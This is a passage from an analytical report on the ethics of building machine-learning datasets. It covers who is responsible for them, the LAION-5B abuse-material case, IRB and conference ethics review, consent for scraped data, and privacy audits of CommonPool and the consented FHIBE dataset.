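| Employing institution | Pay for upkeep, replace a maintainer who leaves, check a release against the approved plan | Direct volunteers or partners elsewhere |
| Conference | Refuse a paper, attach conditions, require a named contact | Inspect billions of items or supervise a dataset for years |
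| Host | Restrict or stop downloads, post warnings, contact registered downloaders | Confirm how creators collected the data, or remove copies elsewhere |
| Downstream user | Test the data for its own purpose, delete withdrawn data, abandon a harmful use | Repair a collection that lacked permission |
| Communities described | Report harm, advise on categories, set terms if creators give them the power | Check data they cannot see, or enforce terms alone |

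Some duties require two parties to act. When a creator discovers a serious fault in a dataset, for example, the creator knows what is wrong and the host may know whom to tell. If each waits for the other, no one tells users about the fault.

### How researchers assign responsibility

Two studies examined where people in the field think responsibility lies. The first, *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022), used what researchers wrote about their own work. In 2021 NeurIPS encouraged but did not require authors to discuss possible negative effects on society, and 768 papers, or 32.9% of the total, included such discussions. The study analysed a random sample of 231 of these, along with all 96 publicly available ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers.

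Authors often attributed harm to how other people might use their work. They wrote about malicious users in 14% of the statements and about harm from using the work outside its intended setting in 18%. In 7.8%, they wrote that theoretical work has no effect on society. They proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 11%, and in five papers (2.2%) they had taken steps to do so.

Liu and colleagues found that authors passed the responsibility to three parties: practitioners who apply the work, the subfield and future researchers. Authors typically asked practitioners to take "care" but gave little advice on how. In an appeal to the subfield, one team working on clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, wrote that clustering in general can raise problems of fairness and privacy, so they did not expect their method to add any new ones. If a whole subfield reasons this way, no one in it has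 to deal with these problems.

One NeurIPS ethics reviewer defended the use of two questionable image datasets by arguing that the matter "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". Another asked authors to stop using Tiny Images, which its creators had already withdrawn. The authors complied and explained that they had used it because an earlier published paper had. Ethics reviewers asked for more discussion of a problem in 51% of reviews and for steps to reduce it in 27%. NeurIPS rarely made acceptance conditional on following the reviewers' advice, and it checked that authors had followed it only in those cases.

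*The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) cites these findings as evidence about dataset creators. This goes beyond what they show, because the sample came from NeurIPS papers in general, whose main contribution was often a model, algorithm or system, and only some of the researchers had made datasets. The statements also record what authors were willing to tell reviewers, which may differ from what they believe. Ethics reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, were not public, so the more serious cases may be missing.

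In *Advancing Data Equity*, Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 language-technology practitioners in the United States in late 2023 and held a focus group with five of them in March 2024. About 77% of those surveyed said data science teams have an important or very important responsibility to build systems that represent users' experiences accurately. The same share had collected or annotated data, but only 23% had any experience of reducing bias in training data.

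The survey also asked respondents to rank six groups by their responsibility for preventing discriminatory, harmful or unfair AI. Governments ranked as most responsible, and technology companies and data scientists as least. Since a ranking has to put some group last, respondents could still believe both that data teams have duties and that only governments can make everyone carry them out.

The focus group suggested why the duty so seldom leads to practical experience. One language engineer said that finding a bias can cost an employer money and damage its reputation, and mentioned short contracts that do not meet workers' basic needs. Cunningham and colleagues recruited partly through networks concerned with fairness in AI, and warn that respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject. With 47 people, the percentages are rough at best. Even so, a group probably more committed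 than average placed its own profession near the bottom.

### LAION-5B: what each actor knew

LAION-5B is a public list of 5.8 billion links to images, each with a caption. The non-profit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) created it to give outside researchers something comparable to the private collections of companies such as OpenAI. According to the datasheet in the 2022 paper *LAION-5B*, unpaid researchers and developers did the work, coordinating on a public chat server, and two companies sponsored it: Hugging Face and Stability AI, the firm behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

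Between September 2021 and January 2022, the volunteers filtered more than 50 billion images from Common Crawl. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. For each image vector *a* and caption vector *b*, their program computed the cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It kept English pairs that scored above 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26, or roughly one image in nine. This score measures whether a caption fits its picture, so an accurately captioned picture of a crime would pass the filter.

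Other software therefore estimated how likely each image was to be unsafe, and LAION removed some images and tagged others. The *LAION-5B* datasheet lists sexually explicit, racist and abusive content among the dataset's known contents, and warns that people should "under no circumstance" put models into production using the dataset as it stood. The warning may have been sincere, but nothing enforced it. LAION released its list under a licence that permits commercial use, and one of its sponsors sold image generation.

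On 19 December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a report by its chief technologist, Thiel (2023). CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers used tools such as PhotoDNA, which reduces an image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with fingerprints of known abuse images, so they did not have to view any abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports more than 3,000 suspected instances, and LAION reports 1,008 validated links.

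LAION withdrew the dataset the same day. In 2024 it compared fingerprints of the images with lists from three organisations. The Internet Watch Foundation's lists produced 18 matches, the Canadian centre's 1,129 and Stanford's 1,714, or 2,236 separate links after removing overlap. LAION (2024) calls this an upper bound, but the count covers only images that were already on the organisations' lists.

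The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs. People who want it must state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements.

LAION knew of the risk in advance. 404 Media, a technology news site, found public chat messages in which its leaders acknowledged that such material might end up in their datasets, and LAION's own announcement of August 2021 described filters against it. LAION did not know which particular links led to the material, but it could have tried to find out before release by checking images against known lists, as the Stanford Internet Observatory now recommends. From March 2023 it even had fingerprints of the images, computed to prevent anyone from inserting altered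 pictures.

However, one partner would not have been enough. LAION was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation when the report came out, but the foundation's lists accounted for fewer than 1% of the links eventually removed. LAION accepts "full accountability" for its publications but stresses its limited resources. Its dated record of every comparison is a good example of answering for a decision, though it came two and a half years after the dataset's release.

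The Stanford researchers also had to choose whether to warn LAION privately before publishing their report. LAION complains that it heard about the report from Bloomberg a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. If so, LAION could have taken its list of links offline sooner had Stanford warned it, though a warning would not have reached people who already had copies. The researchers did report the links to child-protection bodies in the United States and Canada.

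Reviewers saw the dataset before most users did. The University of Washington's human-subjects office told the team that it needed no board review because the data was public and the team did not intervene with the people in it. NeurIPS's ethics review found no serious ethical issues. Neither could have inspected billions of images, but the team had disclosed abusive content in the datasheet, so NeurIPS could have made acceptance conditional on a check against known lists.

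Hugging Face sponsored and hosted the list. It stored links and captions, so scanning the pictures would have meant downloading them from all over the web. Restricting access would have been much easier. The cleaned version has had restricted access since 2024, and the original could have had it in 2022. LAION's page on Hugging Face still offered the cleaned version in April 2026.

**Companies that trained models on the dataset** could have done more, because they had to download the pictures for training and could have scanned them on arrival. Stability AI sponsored the dataset, so it had good reason to know about the datasheet's warning. After the report, Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. According to Fortune (2023), the observatory asked people who had built training sets from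 LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned. Thiel also urged platforms such as the model-sharing site CivitAI to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion that lacked safeguards.

Holders of old copies of LAION-5B can compare them with Re-LAION-5B and delete the links missing from the new version. The comparison does not reveal which links are illegal, because LAION also removed tens of millions of harmless ones. Nobody can check whether every holder has deleted the missing links.

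Regulators said the least in public, but their role was the clearest. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) stated that EU privacy law required the immediate deletion of the abuse data. In this case legal liability, unlike the datasheet's warnings, left no doubt about who had to act.

The people in the pictures had a search tool and a removal form, which could take a link off the list but could not take the picture off the web. No one could expect an abused child to use them, so adults at an organisation with time and expertise had to act instead. Human Rights Watch did this for a separate group of pictures, sending LAION 399 links to images that might reveal children's private information. LAION could confirm the problem for only some of them and removed every link that matched.

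## Ethical review: who checks a dataset, and when

The University of Washington's human-subjects office was applying US research rules in the usual way when it told the LAION team that no board review was needed. Those rules arose from abuses in medical and behavioural research, and they protect people whom researchers treat, question or observe. A person whose photograph appears in a web crawl has usually had no contact with a researcher.

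The office was acting for an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on human subjects before it starts. Some funders also check a project's ethics before they release money, and some conferences check the paper once the work is done.

### Who counts as a human subject

In the United States, an IRB's jurisdiction depends on the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human participants. They bind institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow them. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, work through the definitions. Research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher either

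- obtains information through intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses it, or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

Interaction includes any communication with the person. Intervention means doing something to the person or their surroundings, such as drawing blood. A project needs to go to an IRB only if it has human subjects. Kaushik and colleagues stress that researchers cannot grant themselves an exemption from full review, so they must submit such a project even when they expect to be exempt.

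The clause on private information covers data that researchers obtain without contacting anyone. Under the Common Rule, information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded. It is also private if people provided it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it won't be made public, as with a medical record. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows, or could readily find out, who it is about. But the rule exempts secondary research on identifiable private information that is publicly available.

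Suppose the team behind the invented forum dataset works at a US university that follows the Common Rule.

| Question | People who wrote the posts | Crowdworkers who labelled them |
|---|---|---|
| Is the project research? | Yes, if the team wants to learn something general about mood and language | Yes, for the same reason |
| Are they living individuals? | Mostly, though some members of a health forum will have died | Yes |
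| Does the team interact with them? | No, it copies pages | Yes, it sends instructions and collects answers |
| Is the information about them? | Yes, it describes their illnesses and feelings | The labels describe the posts |
| Is it identifiable and private? | Often identifiable, but not private if anyone can read the forum | Payment details may be, but the team does not study them |
| Likely result | Not human subjects | Not human subjects on a narrow reading, though some boards would disagree |

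For the members, the result depends almost entirely on the forum's settings. If people had to register and get a moderator's approval before reading, they could reasonably expect some privacy, and the IRB would probably have jurisdiction. The team would also need review if it wrote to members to ask their ages, since that is interaction. This gives researchers an odd incentive to copy people's posts without contacting them, because contacting them requires forms that copying does not.

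Most scraped datasets go unreviewed because their creators download pages that anyone can open and never interact with the people who wrote them. Datasets made by filtering or relabeling scraped ones usually go unreviewed too, since they also use public material. The Common Rule does not apply to firms that take no federal money and have not committed to following it, whatever data they collect.

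### Public posts under European rules

By contrast, the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A public post therefore remains personal data if someone can trace it to its writer. Health information gets extra protection unless the person has "manifestly made public" that information. Lawyers could argue about whether posting under a nickname on a patients' forum meets that exception, but in the EU the forum team would have legal duties either way.

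National and institutional rules, which vary, determine whether a project must go to an ethics committee; the GDPR itself does not require it. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research-funding programme, has a common procedure for the projects it funds. Applicants complete an ethics self-assessment with questions about human participants and personal data, including the reuse of existing datasets. The European Commission can have experts examine the answers and can add conditions to the grant agreement. A forum team applying for this funding would have to declare the posts even though they were public. Without a grant, the same team might face only its own university's policy, so European researchers can go without ethics review too, though privacy law still applies.

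### Data from workers and data about workers

Whether crowdworkers are human subjects is harder to settle, because the research team interacts with them. Kaushik and colleagues distinguish information *about* a worker from information that only comes *from* one. In one study they discuss, researchers asked crowdworkers to write seven truths and seven plausible lies each, recorded their age and gender, and analysed how deception varied with both. Those workers were human subjects. Workers who mark the parts of speech in a sentence supply information about the sentence, so under this distinction they are not human subjects.

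The argument for leaving such workers out of the definition starts from the fact that researchers often do the same labelling themselves. One group hired crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justified a label, while another did its own highlighting. If the task is the same, either the crowdworkers and the researchers were both human subjects or neither were. Nobody thinks that researchers who label their own data are experimenting on themselves. And if supplying any information to a project made someone a subject, every laboratory's staff would qualify. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that these crowdworkers are extra labour for the research team.

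University review boards differ on what counts as human-subjects research. Whittier College's guidance suggests that interviews about things, products or policies may fall outside it. Loyola University's guidance covers any project in which researchers interact with participants and publish the data, whatever the data is about. The forum team could therefore get opposite answers from two universities.

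Mood labels are also hard to place in a single category. A worker who labels a post "sad" is describing the post, but readers differ, so the label also reflects how that worker perceives sadness. The information is more clearly about the workers if the team keeps every individual label to preserve disagreement, or compares how older and younger workers responded.

A team can also avoid review by splitting the work. The loophole that Kaushik and colleagues describe has two versions.

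In the first, one group hires crowdworkers, trains a model on their answers and releases the answers with an anonymous code for each worker. This group may not need review, because it has not analysed anything about the workers. A second group then downloads the release and studies the workers. It may not need review either, because it has not interacted with anyone and holds no identifiable private information. If a single group had done both, an IRB would have reviewed the questions, the treatment of the workers and the protections for them. Kaushik and colleagues found a real case of this. Three groups released language datasets with anonymous worker codes, and Geva, Goldberg and Berant later used such data to show that models trained on some workers' writing did not generalise to other workers' writing. They also trained models to predict which worker had written a text.

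That research looks harmless, and the split may not have been planned. The risk is greater when the work is unpleasant. In another project, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and the researchers sorted the offensive language into types. Someone with the full records could infer which workers were most willing to use each type of abuse. Anonymous codes give those workers some protection from later readers, but no board would have asked how the first team treated them.

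In the second version, one team splits its study into two protocols. Under the first, it collects information both from and about workers but analyses only the information from them. It then anonymises all the data and analyses the information about workers under a new protocol.

Kaushik and colleagues would close the first gap by adding "or releases" to the Common Rule's clause on interaction, which already covers a researcher who uses, studies or analyses the information. A team could get around this by keeping its data private, so they also suggest that IRBs assess a portfolio of related studies together. Researchers would then have to say in advance what they might ask, which is difficult in a field where people often collect data before they think of questions. The added wording is more practical, but it would not protect the forum's members, because the team obtained their posts without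 interacting with them.

For workers who are not human subjects, Kaushik and colleagues look to employment and workplace-safety rules. This is reasonable in principle, because a person who reads 5,000 posts about illness needs breaks, fair pay and perhaps counselling, which an IRB is poorly suited to provide. But platforms commonly engage crowdworkers as independent contractors, with few of an employee's protections, so these workers may be covered by neither an IRB nor employment rules.

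### How often papers mention review

*Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (Santy, Rani and Choudhury, 2021) searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP) for phrases such as "ethics committee", "review board" and "consent form", and checked many of the matches by hand. Fewer than 0.8% of papers published since 2006 had sought ethical approval. Among those published since 2016, the share was just under 1.3%.

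The percentage is low partly because the search covered every paper, including those on algorithms that involved no human participants. It is more informative to look only at papers that used crowdworkers. Shmueli and colleagues, whose figures Kaushik and colleagues cite, counted 703 of these at three leading language conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14, about 2%, described IRB review or an exemption. Many of the others may have needed neither, if the distinction between "about" and "from" is right, but their authors seldom reported that anyone had considered the question.

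Santy and colleagues also recorded what the approvals were for in 58 papers published outside workshops. Researchers had sought approval for collecting data in 24 papers, for annotation in 20, for user studies in 12, for scraping in seven and for repurposing existing data in one. This pattern is consistent with the Common Rule, under which contact with people triggers review but copying their words usually does not.

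Papers from companies mentioned ethical review least often, in one of 841 cases, compared with 52 of 7,730 papers from universities. Santy and colleagues suggest that companies may collect data in a separate process that the paper doesn't describe. About 35% of papers mentioned review at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction where most papers include a user study, so computer scientists can make a habit of it.

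*Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton, 2021) examined computer-vision datasets from 1994 to 2020 and found that only 5 of 100 papers introducing datasets with human subjects mentioned an IRB or equivalent review. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) repeats this figure, which is often applied to the whole field of AI research. But it covers only computer vision, and the period studied began long before most researchers in that branch worried about the people in their pictures.

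Research described in a paper that doesn't mention ethical review may still have been reviewed, though Santy and colleagues think researchers who had obtained a review would almost always have mentioned it. All these counts stop at 2020, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one for 2025 or 2026.

### What authors tell NeurIPS

A new count should be easier, because NeurIPS now asks authors in its paper checklist whether their paper describes risks to study participants, whether they disclosed those risks, and whether they obtained IRB approval or an equivalent. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and give a reason. "N/A" means the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects.

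Three papers show how authors answer the question when a few people rate a system's output. *AmaraSpatial-10K* (2026), which introduces a collection of 3D models, answers "N/A" because the raters were three company employees doing their jobs and the task carried no risk. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) also answers "N/A", explaining that its authors treated the annotation as "minimal-risk internal research" and obtained no formal approval. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), in which experts rated proposed molecules, answers "no" on the ground that the study carries no risk.

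All three teams may have been right not to seek approval, because ratings of molecules, pictures and 3D models are mostly information about those things. But two teams relied on low risk, and the third gave it as one of its reasons, although risk does not determine whether someone is a human subject. Under the Common Rule, low risk helps an IRB decide how closely to review a project that already has human subjects. None of the teams mentioned asking a board in their answers.

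In these papers, similar situations led to one "no" and two "N/A" answers, so a researcher counting the answers would also have to read every justification.

NeurIPS does not require IRB approval. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (2022), by the ethics chairs Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, explains that access to such boards varies too much between countries. The checklist refers authors to the rules of their own country and institution. NeurIPS's code of ethics requires researchers to follow their institution's procedures when they interact directly with participants, so scraped data is treated much as it is under the Common Rule.

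### How conference ethics review works

In conference ethics review, ethics reviewers check submitted papers. NeurIPS piloted this review in 2020 and expanded it in 2021. The NeurIPS dataset track follows the same procedure as the rest of the conference.

Technical reviewers, or the area chairs who supervise them, first flag papers that seem to raise an ethical problem. In 2022 the organisers also searched for words such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" to find papers that reviewers had missed. Volunteers with relevant expertise then read the flagged papers. That year the chairs invited 328 people, and 128 agreed to serve.

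For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) asked each ethics reviewer to review up to five papers, most of them between 6 and 20 July. Reviewers comment on risks and recommend ways to reduce them. Authors see the comments but not the reviewers' names, and may make the ethics reviews public if their paper is accepted.

Ethics reviewers advise the main programme committee, which alone decides which papers to accept. In rare cases, the committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the code of ethics. When it has done so, according to NeurIPS, it has given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

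The most informative figures on datasets come from 2022, when reviewers flagged 81 papers in the dataset track and ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31, including with consent, privacy and web scraping. Luccioni and colleagues, the ethics chairs, classed the problems as minor in two papers, serious in 25 and severe in four. They recommended rejection or conditional acceptance only for the severe cases, and the track's chairs made the final decisions.

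| Year | Flagged papers, whole conference | Share of submissions | Flagged papers, dataset track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 474 | 4.37% | 112 of 447 (25.06%) |
| 2023 | 502 | 3.77% | 107 of 976 (10.96%) |
| 2024 | 958 | 5.48% | No separate figure |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023) and those for 2024 from NeurIPS (2024). The 2023 chairs reported 112 flagged dataset papers for 2022, while their predecessors had reported 81, and neither post explains the difference. With the lower number, the share flagged in 2022 would be about 18%, which is still higher than in 2023. The chairs took the fall as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. This interpretation was optimistic, since the share for the whole conference then rose above its 2022 level.

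Whether a paper is flagged also depends on the reviewer. Of the 81 dataset papers flagged in 2022, 50 had no apparent ethical problem. In the main track, reviewers flagged more than 112 papers without giving a reason. A change in the flag rate may therefore reflect new instructions or more nervous reviewers as much as a change in the research.

Language conferences have tried to discourage reviewers from flagging papers for ethics review unnecessarily. Alikhani and Prabhakaran wrote *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (2024) for reviewers at ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They explain that a paper does not need full ethics review merely because it uses data, employs human annotators or covers a sensitive topic. Reviewers who find a problem with consent or copyright can usually raise it in their ordinary review.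 Work with marginalised communities, or annotation that may traumatise the annotators, may justify a closer look.

Under this guidance, the forum dataset might get a full review because of what its crowdworkers had to read, while the technical reviewers would ordinarily handle the forum members' lack of consent. Alikhani and Prabhakaran define a substantial ethical issue as one that increases the risk of harm beyond the field's current norms. This definition keeps the workload down, but it is a weak check on scraping because scraping is one of those norms.

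Follow-up is another weakness. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs describe contacting reviewers and chasing reviews outside the main reviewing system, and ask to be involved after papers are accepted. Without that involvement, they cannot easily tell whether authors made the changes they promised.

Conference review also comes late. For NeurIPS 2026, authors had to submit their papers and give reviewers access to the dataset by 6 May, two months before the main ethics review period. By then the forum team would have copied the posts and paid the workers. An ethics reviewer could ask the team to restrict access or remove usernames, but not to reconsider whether to collect the posts.

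### Review before the money arrives

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier. Researchers applying to the university's AI grant programme describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines responds and can ask for changes, and the programme releases the money only after the researchers have completed the process. Luccioni and colleagues report that Stanford, Microsoft and DeepMind all said NeurIPS's ethics review helped prompt their own.

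The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. According to its founders, the problems it raised most often were harm to minority groups, research plans that left out affected people, possible misuse, and who was represented in the data. In the founders' follow-up survey, 58% of researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again. These self-reports, collected by the people who built the system, show that researchers found the process tolerable and made some changes, but not that the resulting research did less harm.

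The panel would probably ask the forum team about insurers, the sort of long-range effect that an IRB should not consider under US rules. It could do so while the team still had time to choose a less sensitive source. However, its power depends on the grant. A student can scrape a forum without applying for one, and LAION's volunteers worked largely outside the grant system. A project may also change after it receives funding, particularly if the team has yet to choose its data.

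### Should IRBs review datasets?

In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found pornographic images and other problems in collections that researchers used every day. They hoped their work would lead to mandatory IRB review of large-scale dataset curation.

One argument for reviewing datasets before collection is that similar risks should be treated alike. A person whose illness appears in a dataset can lose a job or an insurance policy whether the researcher interviewed her or copied her post. The Common Rule protects her if she was interviewed but usually not if her post was copied, even though she then does not know that the research is happening. Review before collection can also prevent copies from being made, which no later check can do. Santy and colleagues point out that even a conscientious NLP researcher may lack the ethical and legal expertise to judge the risks of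 a new dataset.

Critics can reply that IRB members may lack the relevant expertise too. Many boards know clinical trials better than web crawls, and a member who has never used a search engine to trace an "anonymous" sentence to its writer may approve a release too easily. The disagreement between Whittier and Loyola suggests that boards already struggle with simpler questions. Boards can partly address this because the Common Rule lets them bring in outside specialists, though a large university can find them more easily than a small college can.

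Delay is a fair concern in a field where a dataset may be out of date within a year, but most projects would not need the full procedure. Kaushik and colleagues note that certifying an exemption usually takes less work and time than a full review, and a short form could similarly identify datasets that don't need one. The bigger practical difficulty is that many dataset creators have no board to apply to. A strict requirement would exclude volunteers and researchers in countries with few IRBs, unless conferences accepted some equivalent, as the NeurIPS checklist already does.

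Even with better staffing, IRBs would still focus on individual participants. If the insurer refuses cover to people who write like the forum's depressed members, most of those it turns away will never have posted on the forum. A board that reviewed the dataset would ask about the members' privacy and could approve it without considering the insurer's applicants. Extending IRB review would therefore protect the people in a dataset but leave out many others whom a system trained on it can hurt. Protecting them requires something like Stanford's panel, or a change to the rule on long-range effects.

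Kaushik and colleagues argue against expanding the definition of a human subject to include all crowdworkers. Their argument is persuasive for crowdworkers, who perform part of the research, but it does not apply to the forum's members, who were not helping with research when they described their symptoms.

A narrow extension of ethical review seems justified. Boards should review a project before collection if the team intends to release data about identifiable people, even if that data is already public. They should save full review for sensitive subjects such as health or for uses such as face recognition. The forum dataset would get a full review, and a set of rated 3D models would get none. A web-scale collection such as LAION-5B would also need review, so that a board could ask how the team planned to check for abuse material. A second, brief check before release could catch departures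 from the approved plan, such as those in the Duke MTMC project.

When a dataset's creators have no ethics board, the host might be the only body able to check the dataset before others download it. Longjohn and colleagues argue that repositories should carry out at least basic ethical checks, though they acknowledge that general repositories do not have specialists for every subject. They suggest that repositories consult outside networks of experts or require a peer-reviewed paper with each dataset. Zenodo and Mendeley, two popular repositories, regard themselves as infrastructure and do not review the data they store.

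## Consent: whether people agreed to be in the data

An ethics committee normally asks whether a study's participants consented. Few scraped datasets go before one, so their creators may never have to answer that question.

In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues at Sony AI (2023) divide informed consent into three elements: information, comprehension and voluntariness. People must know enough about a project to decide whether to join, understand what the researchers tell them, and be free from coercion and undue influence. Voluntariness includes the right to withdraw later. The paper is about images of people, but its definition comes from general research ethics and applies equally well to text.

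A signed form does not guarantee all three elements. In one study, researchers obtained consent and then trained a model to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart. Critics pointed out that such a model could help surveil Uyghurs, so the people photographed may not have known what they were agreeing to. In another project, meant to reduce racial bias, collectors approached homeless people of colour, who may have found a small payment hard to refuse.

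Some dataset creators deliberately collected images of people without their consent. In 2014, the makers of the Brainwash dataset used a webcam to record customers in a San Francisco café of the same name. The makers of UnConstrained College Students photographed students from a distance without their knowledge, and presented this as an advantage because the students were not posing. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* notes that people who agree to be in a dataset have not necessarily agreed to every use of it.

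### What a forum member agreed to

Suppose a member of the invented health forum posts publicly, under a nickname, that her medication has stopped working and asks whether this has happened to anyone else. She has agreed to let other patients read and answer the post, and she probably knows that strangers might see it too, but she has not agreed to let a university copy it, pay someone to label her mood and publish the result.

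**Public availability** does not establish that a post's writer agreed to every later use of it. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, so using a symptom told to fellow patients in an insurer's training data may be inappropriate. Legal scholars add that a public post in an old thread has practical obscurity, meaning that it is protected by being hard to find, and that a searchable dataset removes this protection.

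Researchers can fairly reply that historians and journalists quote public statements without permission. Consent is not the only possible justification for using someone's words. But a team that relies on another justification, such as the value of the research, should state and defend it, and should not say that the members consented.

A member who accepts the forum's terms makes an agreement with its operator. The terms might allow the operator to share posts "for research purposes", but few members will have read that clause, and a patient with a rare illness may have no other forum to join. The agreement is therefore weak on all three elements of consent. If the member writes about her son, she has also accepted the terms on his behalf, and he may not know the forum exists.

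A copyright licence sets out who may copy a work. Andrews and colleagues describe a "Creative Commons loophole", in which dataset creators treat an open licence on a photograph as permission from the person in it. The photographer can license the picture but cannot waive the subject's privacy. Similarly, a forum member who puts an open licence on a post about her sister's diagnosis cannot consent for her sister.

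Dataset creators who offer only **a chance to opt out** treat silence as agreement. FFHQ, a collection of faces scraped from Flickr, lets people ask for removal. Andrews and colleagues call this option hollow for people who may not know they are included. Even those who find out may not get their data removed. When someone discovered their medical records through LAION-5B, one of its authors replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

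### When a member deletes her post

A year later the member deletes her post, perhaps because she regrets writing it or is just tidying her account. The dataset still contains the text, and the team receives no notice that the original is gone.

The team could have published links to the posts instead of their text. Each new user would then have to fetch the posts from the forum and would not get any that members had deleted. This better respects members' decisions to delete their posts, but researchers who downloaded the dataset in different years would have different data and might not be able to reproduce each other's results. Copies downloaded before a post was deleted would also still contain it.

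The image dataset DataComp CommonPool stores captions with links to the images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21.4% of the links in a sample failed when downloaded in April 2025, although all of them had worked two years before. About a third of the failures were dead links, and in 19% of the failures the website refused access. The captions stayed in the dataset, including any that named people. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether a missing image had disappeared because the people in it wanted it gone. For a health forum, the safer rule is to treat a deleted post as a withdrawal of consent and remove it from the next version without asking for a reason.

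### The argument from scale

Defenders of web scraping can argue that consent is impossible for datasets with billions of images. The team collecting the images has no contact details for most of the people in them, and would have to identify those people before asking permission, which would invade their privacy. If consent were required, the argument goes, there would be no large public datasets, and only companies with private collections could study how large models learn. On this view, dataset creators should filter out sensitive material before release and remove whatever people later object to.

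The point about identification is a good one, but if a team cannot ask people, that does not mean they have agreed. The team has other options, such as building a smaller dataset or leaving out sites where people discuss their health.

The argument that consent is impossible also fails for many datasets that are not very large. The forum has one operator and registered accounts, so the team could ask the operator to send every member an invitation. This would be possible even though it would probably bring the project before a review board and would skew the data if the most depressed members were the least likely to reply.

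Removal requests are a poor substitute for consent because they come after the data has been copied. BigCode applies them only to future versions of its code dataset. Hong and colleagues point out that a person who finds herself in a widely used dataset would have to write to every developer who had downloaded it, and no register of those developers exists. Search tools that help people find themselves in a dataset also help stalkers find them.

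### What the filters missed in CommonPool

CommonPool is also a good test of filtering. Its creators released it in April 2023 as a table of 12.8 billion image links and captions from web crawls made between 2014 and 2022. They wrote in its datasheet that the presence of sensitive data was "highly likely", and the download program blurs detected faces unless the user turns blurring off.

Hong and colleagues examined a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries. They used software to read text inside images and flag possible names, card numbers and similar details. The software raised many false alarms, so they checked flagged items by eye before counting them. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. They also found a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

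They made two estimates for the whole dataset:

- **Résumés.** A keyword search produced 3,634 images that they could download, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. For 168 of these, they found an online profile or news item that matched the résumé on at least three details. Scaled up, that gives between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of traceable people (a 95% confidence interval).
- **Unblurred faces.** They ran a second face detector on 100,000 images. In 1,445 of them it found a face where the creators' tool had found none, and a manual check confirmed human faces in 854. That implies 100 to 119 million images with faces that the blurring missed completely.

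Both figures are probably too low, because the text searches were mainly in English and the second detector also misses faces. Most of the missed faces were tiny, though, so many would be hard to recognise. The audit could not measure how many people had consented to anything, but someone who posted a résumé in 2015 to find a job could hardly have agreed to its use in training image models that did not yet exist.

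In fewer than 1% of the test images, the blurring tool missed every face. A creator could find and fix such errors by hand in a dataset of thousands of images, but in CommonPool they affect more than 100 million. Filtering is therefore unreliable at the same scale that makes consent impractical.

### What consent costs

Two years after making their recommendations, several of the same Sony researchers published a dataset that follows them. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Developers can use it to test whether vision systems work equally well for everyone.

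Participants submitted photos of themselves after reading consent forms that explained how others would use the images and their biometric data. The median participant earned 12 times the applicable minimum wage. The team painted over bystanders who had not consented, and the dataset's terms of use forbid trying to identify anyone. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the payment, and the team tries to replace their images with similar ones. Copies may remain elsewhere, but participants know that the dataset exists and whom to contact.

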